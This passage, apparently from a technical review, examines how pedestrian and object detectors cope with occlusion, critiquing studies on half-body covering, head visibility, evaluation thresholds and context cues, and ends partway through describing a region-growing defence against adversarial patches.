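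If the researchers kept these defaults, and if Voxel51's was the same in 2022, the minimum confidence for reporting a box was thirty times lower for SSD than for Faster R-CNN. SSD's threshold must have been below 0.3, because its one correct box in the 84-box example had a confidence of about 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 would have removed that box and probably most of the 83 false ones. SSD's apparent strength up to 60% occlusion may therefore be due in large part to a low threshold.

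The threshold also affects mAP. Suppose a test set contains 100 people. A detector finds 60 of them with confidence above 0.3 and no false positives. Below 0.3 it finds another 20, mixed with enough false boxes to bring the average precision at those hits down to 0.5. With every box included,

AP = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70

If the software discards detections with confidence below 0.3, recall stops at 0.6 and AP can't exceed 0.60. The detector recognises people as well as before, but its AP has dropped by ten points.

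Adding another thousand false boxes with lower confidence than the last hit would leave the first score at 0.70, because AP counts precision only where recall increases. This is how SSDlite could produce even more false positives than SSD and still score higher at almost every occlusion level. A detector with a high mAP can still produce many low-confidence false detections, so a system designer also needs to know the hit rate at a threshold the system can use.

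A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all seven produced the same number of false positives per image, as street benchmarks do when reporting miss rates. Without that adjustment, the results show that detection declines with occlusion, but not which architecture best finds hidden people.

A low-confidence box around a half-hidden pedestrian could still be useful to a car if another sensor could confirm it. Gilroy and colleagues suggest adding a step that estimates occlusion and uses it to decide how much priority to give a camera detection when the car combines data from its sensors. This might keep some of SSD's low-confidence but correct detections without making the car brake for the other 83 boxes.

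### Newer detectors

The seven designs date from the second half of the 2010s. The five in PyTorch's list score 21.3 to 37.9 on COCO, while the best YOLO27 model of 2026 scores 60.4 on the same task. According to Sapkota and Karkee, the deeper layers of this model use self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. The model might therefore use more of a person's surroundings when most of the body is hidden, but we can't tell from a COCO score whether it does.

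The peer-reviewed version of the experiment, *Replacing the human driver* (2023), also covers seven detectors. Later studies have tested newer models under difficult conditions, but measured the difficulty on different scales. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues applied 59 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and camera faults, to COCO's 5,000 validation images. They tested YOLOv10 in detail and ran further checks on YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR. They measured severity by comparing the damaged image with the original, not by the share of a person that was hidden.

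Recent work also still uses the familiar occlusion bands. *Global Feature Focusing and Information Enhancement Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes a detector that combines the visible parts of a pedestrian with information from the surroundings. Its log-average miss rate on heavily occluded people in CityPersons was 43.7%, 4.4 points lower than its baseline. A single figure for the whole band doesn't show whether the detector starts to fail at 40% occlusion or at 70%, so neither study establishes whether newer detectors still decline most sharply beyond 50%.

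### Does a visible head help?

Gilroy and colleagues also asked whether detectors depend on seeing the head. They split the 820 pedestrians by whether the head was visible and ran Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on both groups. Their text gives 582 pedestrians with a visible head and 252 without, which adds up to 834. A figure in the paper gives 568 with a visible head, which would bring the total to 820.

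In both groups, performance declined as occlusion increased. The researchers concluded that the detectors were not biased towards heads when classifying partly hidden people.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A decline in both groups shows that the rest of the body matters, whether or not the head is visible. Learning whether the head matters too requires comparing the two groups at the same occlusion level. For example, a detector might find 90%, 70% and 50% of people with visible heads at three rising levels of occlusion, and 75%, 55% and 35% of people with hidden heads. Both rates would fall by 40 points, but the rate for people with visible heads would be 15 points higher at every level. Gilroy and colleagues base their conclusion on the falling curves and do not estimate the gap between them.

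Even a measured gap between people with and without a visible head would be hard to interpret. At 72% occlusion, one person might show the head and upper torso, and another the lower torso and one thigh. Either combination makes up 27% of the body. A difference in detection could come from the head, shoulders, hips or thigh, or from the obstacle, since a parked car tends to hide people from below while other objects hide them from above. If both people were detected equally well, the head might still have helped the first, with the hips and thigh making up for its absence in the second.

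The groups are also small and unevenly spread across the ten occlusion levels. The 252 people with hidden heads average only 25 per level, and a 50% hit rate among 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a moderate effect of head visibility could easily go unnoticed. No one with a visible head can be more than 90% hidden, so everyone above that level is in the hidden-head group, and comparing overall scores would favour people with visible heads.

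Scoring by mAP can also hide the benefit of a visible head. Seeing the head might make a detector more likely to report someone behind a wall, but with a box around only the head and shoulders. If the label covers the full body, that detection can count as a miss.

The head may still matter less than expected. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that misses rose much less when a head joint was hidden than when a lower-body joint was, although their comparison also involved parts that tend to be hidden together. A more direct test would use two copies of the same photograph, with the head covered in one and a shin in the other. Each makes up 9% of the body, so the occlusion level would be the same in both. Researchers could then compare hit rates at a fixed number of false positives, using labels that cover only the visible body.

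## Hiding the upper or the lower half of the body

In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) covered either the upper or the lower half of every pedestrian in a set of street images and compared the detections with those on the originals. This is a coarse test of which parts of the body a detector needs. The people, distances and lighting stay the same, so any change in the detections must come from the added obstacle.

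### Three networks and two pasted obstacles

Henriksson and colleagues kept 748 of KITTI's 7,481 annotated images for testing, and 314 of those contain pedestrians. A program pasted either a cardboard carton over each pedestrian's face and shoulders, as if the person were carrying a box, or a brick wall from the waist down, as if the person were walking behind it. The program scaled the object to fit each pedestrian.

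The researchers trained three copies of a small YOLO detector. They trained the first on KITTI's ordinary full-body labels, the second on only the upper half of each pedestrian's label, and the third on only the lower half. The training images did not include the carton or the wall.

Only the labels changed, so the lower-half network was still trained on images of whole people. It may have learned to use a head as a sign that there are legs below, so its score on the original images doesn't measure detection from the legs alone. Its score with the carton in place is a much closer measure.

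### Detection with half the body covered

The table gives each network's mAP for pedestrians, out of 100.

| Network | Original images | Carton over the upper body | Wall over the lower body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-body | 87.4 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Upper-half | 85.2 | 58.4 | 82.3 |
| Lower-half | 84.5 | 78.7 | 63.8 |

Henriksson and colleagues don't give an IoU threshold for these scores. It was probably 0.5, since Onyenweaku and colleagues report a similar score of 88.1 at that threshold for YOLOv8x on KITTI.

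The full-body network still did fairly well with half of each person covered. Its mAP was only 2.6 points lower when the carton hid the upper body than when the wall hid the lower body, which suggests that the upper body is slightly more important. Average confidence differed more, falling from 0.844 on the original images to 0.81 with the wall and 0.704 with the carton. The network lost its detection in 1.0% of frames with the wall (about 3 frames) and 8.3% with the carton (about 26). Henriksson and colleagues count a detection as lost if it disappears or its confidence falls by more than 0.5.

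The two measures can differ because average precision (AP) depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. Suppose a carton lowers the score of every correct detection from 0.85 to 0.6, while all false detections stay below 0.5. The correct detections still rank first, so AP doesn't change. But a car that ignores every detection below 0.7 now misses every pedestrian. Confidence scores are therefore the better measure for a system with a fixed threshold.

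The wall lowered mAP by 5.7 points, although only about three frames lost their detection. Some of the drop in mAP may come from predicted boxes that stop at the top of the wall, because KITTI's labels extend down to the hidden feet.

Each half-body network did worst when the obstacle covered its own half, but the upper-half network still scored 58.4 with a carton over the upper body. The carton may have left some of the arms or waist showing, or the network may have located the upper body from the visible legs. The lower-half network's score fell by 5.8 points with the carton in place, although Henriksson and colleagues had expected little effect because the carton lay mostly outside that network's labelled boxes.

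In one frame, the full-body network missed a pedestrian in the original image but found the same person after the program added a carton. The pedestrian is a tiny figure near the centre of the frame, next to a red vehicle. Henriksson and colleagues call the case odd and don't explain it. If the network's confidence was just too low for a detection, almost any change to the pixels could have raised it above the threshold. The carton may also have made the figure stand out, or looked like a torso.

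Every carton in the test is pasted over a pedestrian, so a network that classified cartons as people would still score hits. Pasting some cartons onto empty pavement would have shown how often this happens.

### Consulting half-body networks when the main one is unsure

With the carton in place, the lower-half network had an average confidence of 0.766 and was more confident than the full-body network in 60% of frames. With the wall, the upper-half network was more confident than the full-body network in 19.7% of frames. Henriksson and colleagues therefore propose a cascade in which the full-body network runs on every image and the half-body networks run only when its confidence is low. If the lower-half network then detects a clear pair of legs, a vote among the three networks can preserve the pedestrian detection.

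They didn't build the cascade, so its hit rate and false alarms are unknown. The mAP scores give little reason to expect a large gain. With the carton, the lower-half network scored 78.7 and the full-body network 79.1. With the wall, the upper-half network was ahead by only 0.6 points. Higher confidence scores don't establish a gain either, because separately trained networks may use different scales. Detections scored 0.77 by one network may be correct no more often than those scored 0.70 by another.

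The cascade could still help if the networks miss different people. Tian and colleagues found that their 45 part detectors did better together than any one did alone. Henriksson and colleagues don't report how often a half-body network found someone the full-body network had missed.

The other drawback is the computing cost. The three networks are the same size, so if the half-body networks run on a share *p* of images,

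average cost = 1 + 2*p*

times the cost of the full-body network alone. Consulting them on one image in ten adds 20%, while consulting them every time triples the cost. Onyenweaku and colleagues measured 77 milliseconds per frame for YOLOv8n, another small detector, on a laptop processor. At that speed, an image that needed all three networks would take about 230 milliseconds if they ran one after another. A car needs enough computing power for these slow frames, however rare they are.

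It's also hard to decide when to run the extra networks. A low-confidence detection is an obvious trigger, but when the main network misses a pedestrian completely, its output looks the same as for an empty street. To catch these people, the half-body networks would have to run on every image without a confident detection, which could be most images on quiet roads.

A single network can do a similar job. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) trained one detector on whole people and eight body parts, including heads, hands and lower legs. Their program raises an alarm when it finds a body part that no "person" box sufficiently covers. They tested three detector designs on 11,691 COCO images. The program flagged 45 to 52% of the images in which the detector had missed someone, and 81 to 85% of its alarms were correct. When they used a second whole-person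 detector instead, it flagged only 3 to 20% of such images, presumably because two detectors trained on the same labels tend to miss the same people.

Training on parts also cut the number of images with a false "person" box by up to half. But the detectors in this test were fairly weak, with an AP of 33 to 43 at an IoU of 0.5, so they left many people for the check to find. A stronger detector would leave fewer, and those might also be harder to find from their parts. The review *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes part-based reasoning as one of the older ideas that have most clearly returned in modern detectors.

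### How much weight the result can bear

The half-body test's biggest weakness is that the carton always covered the upper body and the wall always covered the lower. The carton may have hurt detection more because of what it covered or because of how it looked. Repeating the test with the wall covering the upper body and the carton covering the lower would separate these two explanations.

The obstacles may also have hidden different amounts of the body, but Henriksson and colleagues didn't measure how much each one hid. On the body-part scale that Gilroy and colleagues used, a wall in front of the hips and legs hides 54% of a person. A carton hides 45% if it covers the head, upper torso and both arms, and 63% if it also reaches the hips.

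A pasted object also makes an image look unfamiliar, which can make a network less accurate even when the whole person is visible. Henriksson and colleagues had trained the same networks only in colour, and they also ran them on greyscale copies of the images. With nobody covered, the full-body network's mAP fell to 81.4, about the same as with the wall. They report that it lost its detection in 14.3% of frames, more than with the carton. This figure is hard to reconcile with the average confidence, which fell only to 0.816.

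Another greyscale result looks wrong. The upper-half network scored 58.4 with the carton in colour and 76.8 when the researchers combined the same carton with greyscale, although its average confidence fell from 0.532 to 0.403. They don't comment on the jump, and one of the scores may be a mistake.

Henriksson and colleagues report lost detections and confidence per frame, not per person. They plot one confidence value for each frame and don't explain how they chose it when a frame showed several pedestrians. If they took the highest value, a frame in which the network lost four out of five people would still count as a success.

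With 314 frames, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the carton's 8.3% and about 1 point for the wall's 1.0%, so the choice of frames is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The 2.6-point difference in mAP is less certain, because the researchers trained each network only once and a second run might give a different result.

All three networks were trained only on KITTI, and such networks can do much worse on other images. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested their KITTI-trained YOLOv8x on 350 street images from Lagos, and its mAP fell from 88.1 to 44.8. A copy trained on CityPersons scored 73.6 on the same images. Using a larger network might not have changed the results much. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate about as much for the largest version of YOLOv12 as for the small one.

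### Why the upper body can matter when the head does not

Gilroy and colleagues concluded that their detectors were not biased towards visible heads. Their evidence was weak, but even if they are right, the upper body can still matter more than the legs. The carton covered the shoulders as well as the face, so a detector that relied on the outline of the shoulders, and not the face, would do badly with it and still show no head bias.

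The detectors also had different training. Those in Gilroy and colleagues' test were trained on COCO, whose everyday photographs include people with various body parts out of view. Henriksson and colleagues' networks were trained only on street scenes. Dollár and colleagues and *An Occlusion-Robust Feature Selection Framework in Pedestrian Detection* both report that obstacles in the Caltech street images hide the lower body more often than the head. If KITTI is similar, the networks were trained on many more people with hidden legs than with hidden heads and shoulders. The carton would then reduce detection more because the training images included fewer such cases, even if legs are just as recognisable as the upper body.

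Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this, because hidden lower-body joints raised the miss rate most in their data. But the researchers count a joint as hidden even when the person's own body blocks it. Someone walking away from the camera has hidden eyes and a hidden nose, although the whole head is in view. Eyes were among the joints most often hidden, in nearly half of the pedestrians. The detectors also found people seen from behind slightly more often than people facing the camera. The small rise in the miss rate for hidden head joints is therefore weak evidence of what happens when something covers the head.

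A shoulder can also disappear when a person turns sideways, whereas a hidden ankle more often means a car is in the way. The lower-body penalty therefore includes more cases of heavy occlusion than the upper-body penalty. The upper body could be the more useful half for detection, as Henriksson and colleagues' results suggest, even if hidden legs account for more of the misses on real streets.

The gap between the two halves also depends on the detector. For Khoshkdahan and colleagues' Cascade R-CNN, a hidden left shoulder raised the miss rate about four-fifths as much as a hidden left ankle did. For the small COCO-trained YOLOv12, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate more than twice as much as a hidden shoulder did.

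### Tests with only a head or only legs in view

The closest test of views showing less than half the body comes from robotics, where a camera on a robot may be so near a person that only part of the body fits in the picture. Docekal, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) imitated this by cropping photographs of people in *Human keypoint detection for close proximity human-robot interaction*. Their dataset includes 1,608 images that don't show the head, and they also compared views of the head, legs or arms alone.

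In tests of four programs that locate joints such as shoulders and knees, all four did best when the whole upper body was in view. Three of them first find each person and then look for joints within a box around that person. These did worse with only the legs in view or with the head missing. The fourth, OpenPose, finds joints first and then groups them into people. It failed on most partial views other than a complete upper body.

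These results fit the finding that the upper body is especially useful, but they don't measure person detection directly. Docekal and colleagues scored how close each predicted joint was to its labelled position, so a program could find a person from the legs and still score badly by putting a knee in the wrong place. Docekal and colleagues also describe the results for each view only in words, so the size of the difference between seeing only a head and seeing only the legs is unknown. Cropped photographs contain no obstacle that could mislead the program, so the results may be better than they would be for people standing behind a real wall.

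Some systems depend on the head by design. *Human3R* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs people in three dimensions and finds each person mainly by the head. It can detect someone from a small part of the head, or from the neck, chest or back, but it sometimes misses people whose heads are out of view. When the edge of a training image cut off the head, the researchers taught the model to mark the nearest visible point of the body instead. They suggest that a future version could look for several points across the body, so that a hidden head would matter less.

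## What detection from a part shows about the evidence a detector uses

The full-body network in Henriksson and colleagues' test still found most pedestrians when an obstacle covered either half of the body. This shows that the network doesn't need to see the whole body to detect most pedestrians, but it may still use the body's overall shape when that is visible.

### Sufficient and necessary parts

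A part of the body is sufficient if the detector finds the person when only that part is visible, and necessary if the detector misses the person when only that part is hidden. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both terms for image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. A set of pixels is sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking that set changes the label. Both definitions require the smallest such set. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies the definition of sufficiency to detectors but does not require the smallest set, because finding it would take too much computation.

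A part can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) uses "necessary but insufficient" for a condition that the output requires but that doesn't guarantee the output. If a detector needed both a head and shoulders to detect a person, each part would be necessary but insufficient.

Suppose a detector finds someone from the face alone in one image and from the legs alone in another. Either part is sufficient, so neither seems to be necessary. The evidence is redundant, meaning that the body contains more of it than the detector needs.

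The image with only the legs hides the torso and arms as well as the face. To conclude from it that the detector would cope if only the face were hidden, we have to assume that restoring the torso and arms can't undo the detection. This assumption sometimes fails for image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird that a network labelled "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt, yet the network labelled the complete photograph "ladybug". Such reversals may be rarer with whole body parts, but hiding only the face is a safer way to test whether the detector needs it.

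### Why overall shape may still matter

Even if the face or the legs alone are enough for a detector to report a person, it may also use the body's overall shape when the whole body is visible. For example, two simple detectors could both add 2 points for a face and 2 for a pair of legs, and report a person whenever the score reaches 1.5. The second could also add 3 points if the face is the right distance above the legs.

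| Image | Score from parts only | Score from parts and arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 4 | 7 |
| Face only | 2 | 2 |
| Legs only | 2 | 2 |
| Legs pasted above the face | 4 | 4 |

Both detectors find a person in all four images, and they give the same score when only one part is in view. But the second detector gets 3 of its 7 points for a whole body from how the parts are arranged. Rearranging the parts reveals this difference, because the second detector's score drops from 7 to 4 while the other's stays at 4.

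The example also shows that redundancy has limits. Hiding the legs removes 2 points from the first detector's score, which stays above the threshold. Something that actively lowered the score, such as an adversarial pattern, might still push it below.

### How much redundancy there is

Checks of heat maps, which mark the regions that matter most to a classifier, have revealed redundant evidence in images. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the right label, but removing that patch left the classifier just as confident. The rest of the image must therefore have contained enough evidence too.

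Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how common this is. They divided each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, into a grid of 49 patches. A program then searched for small groups of patches that kept the classifier VGG's confidence to at least 90% of its full-image level when everything else was blanked or blurred. Blurring avoids sharp edges, which can themselves affect the result.

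For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, or about a fifth of the image. The number of separate regions that would each have been enough is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two per photograph with no patches in common, but their breakdown for the same search lists only one such region for 79% of photographs and two to four for 18%, which implies an average much closer to one.

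Even the lower figure probably understates a detector's redundancy. The search started from patches that a heat map had ranked highly, so it could overlook others. The 90% requirement is also strict, because a detector that gives a fully visible person a confidence of 0.95 and has a threshold of 0.3 can lose two-thirds of its confidence and still report the person.

Shitole and colleagues describe the classifier's behaviour as a list of alternatives, each of which may require several patches. For a person, the list might be "a face, or both legs, or a shoulder with an arm". This is more informative than ranking body parts by importance, because an arm could be decisive only when a shoulder is also visible.

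### BagNets: classifying images without their layout

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images without access to overall shape. They modified ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, so that each of its final features depended on only a small square of the image. They built three versions of this network, called BagNet, with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The images were 224 pixels wide, so even the largest square covered only about 2% of the image.

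A BagNet scores every square of an image for every class, averages the scores for each class and turns the averages into probabilities. The position of a square doesn't affect the result, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel squares, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, which set the standard in 2012. The content of small regions was therefore enough for most ImageNet images. The network averaged the evidence from the whole image, however, so these results don't show that a single small square was enough.

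Brendel and Bethge ran several comparisons to test whether ordinary networks work the same way, and the older VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet. When they scrambled images with a method that keeps local textures but destroys the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. If a network just adds up local evidence, the effects of masking each patch separately should sum to the effect of masking them all. For VGG-16 they nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart.

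Deeper networks fit this description less well. The effect of masking parts of the image separately was less accurate in predicting the effect of masking them together, so distant parts affected one another's contribution. Deeper networks were also less sensitive to masking. When the researchers covered the 100 small patches that a BagNet rated most informative, about an eighth of the image, the average probability of the leading class was 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.37 for ResNet-152.

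A later experiment shows why a BagNet's success can't establish how another network works. For *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, trained networks to tell whether an outline was closed or had a gap. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel squares got nearly 90% right, even though the task seems to require following the whole line. It apparently looked for a short line segment with a loose end, which only open outlines had in the training images.

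An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 99.95% on the same task. To find out whether it relied on the same clue, Funke and colleagues added distracting lines that also had short segments and loose ends. The BagNet failed on these images, but ResNet-50 continued to do well. This shows that ResNet-50 didn't depend on the local clue, even though that clue was enough to solve the original task.

Networks can also learn spatial relations when the task requires them. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* found that networks combine fine details into larger features when images have little texture. Even then, the features needed for reliable recognition covered at most 4 to 5% of the image. A network can therefore be sensitive to how an eye and a nose are arranged but make little use of the distance from head to feet.

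### Minimal recognisable images

People can recognise objects from small fragments too. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest fragments that people could still identify. They started with ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object. They made five slightly reduced versions of each photograph by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If people recognised a version, the researchers reduced it again in the same five ways.

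A fragment counted as minimal if more than half of the viewers could name the object but none of its five reduced versions reached that level. About 14,000 people took part online, and together they viewed 3,553 fragments. Each person saw only one fragment from each photograph, because anyone who had seen a larger piece would have known the answer.

The share of people who named the object fell abruptly, by 57 percentage points on average, from a minimal fragment to its least recognisable reduced version. People can recognise the object from a minimal fragment alone, but they need almost everything in it. Removing the same small piece from the full photograph would hardly matter, because other details can replace it.

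Ullman and colleagues also tested computer models on the same fragments and found a drop of 0.14, compared with 0.71 for people. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

Funke and colleagues objected that people had chosen the fragments, since a crop at the limit of human recognition may be well above or below the limit for a network. When they repeated the search using a BagNet to select the crops, the average gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, one further reduction lowered the probability of the right class from 0.9999 to 0.0002. This gap is a change in a single network's confidence, whereas the human gap is a difference in the share of people who succeed. Even so, the result removes the main reason for thinking that only people have such sharp limits.

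If detectors have similar limits, a slightly larger obstacle could turn a confident detection into a miss. The gradual decline that Gilroy and colleagues measured across 820 pedestrians could be an average of many sudden failures at different occlusion levels. To check this, researchers would need to gradually cover the same person.

### From labelling an image to finding a person

Some of this carries over to detectors. Their backbones are usually image classifiers, so they can use the same local features, and scoring a candidate box is also a form of classification. If a beak was often enough for the BagNets to label an image "flamingo", a face could well be enough for a detector to label a box "person".

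But a detector has a harder task than an ImageNet classifier. The classifier can assume that the image shows one of 1,000 known classes, and the top-five measure counts any of its five top guesses, so a vague clue can be enough to tell a flamingo from a typewriter. A detector must also reject background, many times per image. Suppose a strip of dark vertical cloth is enough to trigger "person", and 1% of background boxes contain something similar, such as a drainpipe or a folded parasol. A two-stage detector that scores 1,000 candidate boxes would then report about ten false people in an image. Training should therefore push detectors to require more evidence than a classifier needs.

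A detector must also place the box. Local evidence can show that a leg is present and roughly where it is, but the position of a hidden head has to come from knowledge of how bodies are arranged. When a detector trained on full-body labels draws a correctly sized box from the legs alone, it has used some information about overall shape, at least to place the box.

### Human3R: a head that is necessary by design

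Some models are designed to rely on a particular body part. *Human3R*, the 3D reconstruction model that finds people by their heads, divides each video frame into small patches. A small network scores how likely each patch is to contain the centre of a head. If the score passes a threshold, the model uses that patch's features as the starting point for reconstructing the person's body. If no patch passes, the model has no starting point for that person, even if their legs are clearly visible.

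In practice, a sliver of head or a nearby area such as the neck can be enough for the model to detect a person. But in a crowd, the model can miss someone whose head falls in the same patch as another person's, even if the two bodies are easy to tell apart.

The head can also be enough, at least for finding the person. In close-up video of someone running, with little but the face in view, *Human3R* reconstructed a whole body but showed it standing still, because it defaulted to an average pose for the unseen legs. These findings come from example images, without success rates for each view, so we can't say how often a hidden head causes a miss.

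A detector that needs to see the head to find a person may still use evidence from the rest of the body. The network divides the frame into patches and passes information between them, so the features of the head patch may partly reflect the shoulders and torso. Covering the body but not the head would show how much the body contributes.

### When the confident box is on something else

A detector can also report the right kind of object without having found the one that is hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3, which search an image for whatever a user names in words. The study concerns robots that use such a detector to decide whether to move the camera for a better view.

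The test used simulated scenes in which a target, such as a soup can or milk carton, stood behind a wall of 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items, with 75 scenes at each level. The simulator counted how many pixels of the target the camera could see, so the measure of visibility didn't depend on any detector. At least 40 pixels were visible in every scene with 3 or 6 items, but in only 67% of scenes with 9 items and 12% of scenes with 12 items.

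The table shows how closely each detector's confidence followed the target's visibility. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. A box counts as on the target if its IoU with the target's visible area is above 0.5. For SAM 3, the comparison uses outlines instead of boxes.

| Detector | Correlation between confidence and visibility | Mean confidence, 3 to 12 items | Confident detections on the target, 3 to 12 items |
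|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.00 | 0.40 to 0.39 | 29% to 0% |
| OWLv2 | 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.04 | 100% to 0% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.05 | 100% to 0% |

Grounding DINO's confidence hardly changed as more items hid the target. With 12 items blocking the target, it still reported it in 92% of scenes, because it had found similar items nearby. Confidence fell for OWLv2 and SAM 3, but both could still report a target that was out of sight. When He set OWLv2's threshold low enough to keep 95% of the views in which the target was visible, the model also reported a target in 95% of the most heavily blocked scenes. The equivalent threshold for SAM 3 let through every scene, so we can learn little about that model from it.

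With 12 items, most targets had fewer than 40 visible pixels, compared with about 209 when nothing blocked the view, so no detector could be expected to box them. The fall to 0% is therefore weak evidence of how well these models find a half-hidden object, but it does show that a high score doesn't mean the detector has found the intended object.

Clutter also affected confidence when it didn't hide the target. When he arranged the same items in a ring around the target, Grounding DINO's detection rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring grew. A study that used falling confidence to measure occlusion would have misjudged it in both arrangements.

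In the same test on real video, there were 138 frames where the visible area of the tracked object had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual size. The detector reported the right kind of object in 99% of them, but 94% of those boxes missed the tracked object. He attributes this to other objects of the same kind, which may explain why no box was on target in the three clips that contained one. But only 8% of boxes were on target in the six clips with no second object.

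Some of those misses may come from the scoring, since a box around the whole object has a low IoU with a small visible area. The surroundings may have triggered other boxes, and an IoU score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

For pedestrians, the equivalent mistake would be to count a detection of someone nearby as a detection of the hidden person. Any test of partial views therefore needs to check where the box is, rather than rely on a single confidence value for the whole frame.

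### When the surroundings count as evidence

The surroundings can raise a detector's score even when they contain no other person. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, from human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers are often photographed holding their catch, so fingers were a good predictor of "tench" in the training images. If a researcher covered the fish in a test image, the classifier could still give the right answer, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that it needed very little of the fish.

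King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, use this kind of evidence on purpose. One of their methods multiplies a detector's score for each label by how common that object is in the scene. In their photographs of groceries around one home, orange juice cartons made up 21% of the items in the refrigerator, and tomato soup never appeared there. If a detector gives a half-hidden item in the refrigerator 0.6 for tomato soup and 0.3 for orange juice, multiplication changes the scores to 0 and 0.063, so the label becomes "orange juice" even though the visible part looked more like soup.

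This adjustment raised recall only from 70.3% to 71.0%. Training a separate detector for each kind of scene raised it to 85.5%. The dataset is small, and each of those detectors may also have learned the lighting and typical obstacles of its scene. Still, the gain suggests that knowing the scene can help a lot when an object is partly hidden. An ordinary detector can learn similar associations from its training images without being designed to.

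A detector can use surroundings to detect something completely hidden. *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that finds parts of vehicles, such as wheels, by combining votes from up to 45 kinds of nearby visual cue about where the part should be. Missing cues don't count against a detection, so the program can locate a wheel behind an obstacle from the visible bodywork around it. This is useful for understanding a partly hidden car, but the detection isn't evidence that any of the wheel was visible.

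Tests on people have the same problem. If a detector finds a pair of legs on a pavement below a parked van, the pavement and the van may have contributed to the score. Cropping tightly around the legs removes most of the scene but also changes their apparent size. Blanking out everything except the legs creates an image unlike anything in the training data.

A better control is to put the same part on an unrelated background. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow this, because the mask can be another image. They also define a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the part must produce the same label on every background in a chosen set.

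A full test would include each background without the part as well. Suppose a detector draws a "person" box over the place where the legs are, or would have been, at these rates:

| | Original street | Unrelated backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the legs | 80% | 50% |
| Without the legs | 25% | 2% |

In these invented figures, the detector finds a person in 80% of cases when legs appear in a street (the first cell). It also produces a box in 25% of cases when the street contains no legs, and detection falls to 50% when the legs are moved to unrelated backgrounds. The legs add 48 percentage points on those backgrounds, so they provide real evidence, but the street accounts for part of the 80%.

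In the control, cutting out the legs and pasting them elsewhere leaves an edge, and the new lighting may not match. Pasting the legs back into their original photograph would show how much the cutting alone affects detection. In the images without legs, the filled-in area shouldn't follow the legs' outline, because a grey patch with that outline would preserve their shape. Using several backgrounds reduces the risk that the result depends on one that happens to suggest a person, as an empty chair might.

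A detector that finds legs only in street scenes could still do well on a street benchmark, because pavements and pedestrians usually appear together. It would be less reliable for someone in an unexpected place, such as a driver standing behind a broken-down car on a motorway.

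## Comparing the part with the whole to reveal a hidden person

An adversarial patch on someone's chest can lower the detector's "person" score only if the patch is in the input, so it has no effect when the detector processes just the head. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) uses this to defend against hiding attacks, by looking for people whom the detector finds in a small region of the image but misses when the region is enlarged.

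Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the paper in a security journal.

### The premise

The defence assumes that if a detector can find a person in part of an ordinary image, it can also find them in any larger part that contains the first. Adding the shoulders to a picture of a face should make the person easier to recognise, or at least no harder.

For a series of regions, each containing the one before, we write 1 if the detector finds a person in the region and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary pedestrian might give 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, because the first two regions contain too little of the body. An empty street gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Under the premise, a 0 can never follow a 1. A pedestrian with a patch might give 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the drop from 1 to 0 is the sign of an attack.

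The premise can hold even if some parts of the body are not enough to detect a person. It also doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so the program needs no examples of earlier patches. The paper therefore calls the method signature-independent.

### Growing a region

The program starts with a small block of the image, called a seed, and runs the detector on it. It then enlarges the region in a chosen direction, running the detector after each step. If the detector finds a person in one region but misses them in a larger one, the program raises an alarm.

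The comparison has to track one person, or a bystander could make the result wrong. Suppose the region grows to include both the patch and someone standing nearby. The detector stops detecting the first person but detects the second, so a program that checked only for the label "person" would report no change.

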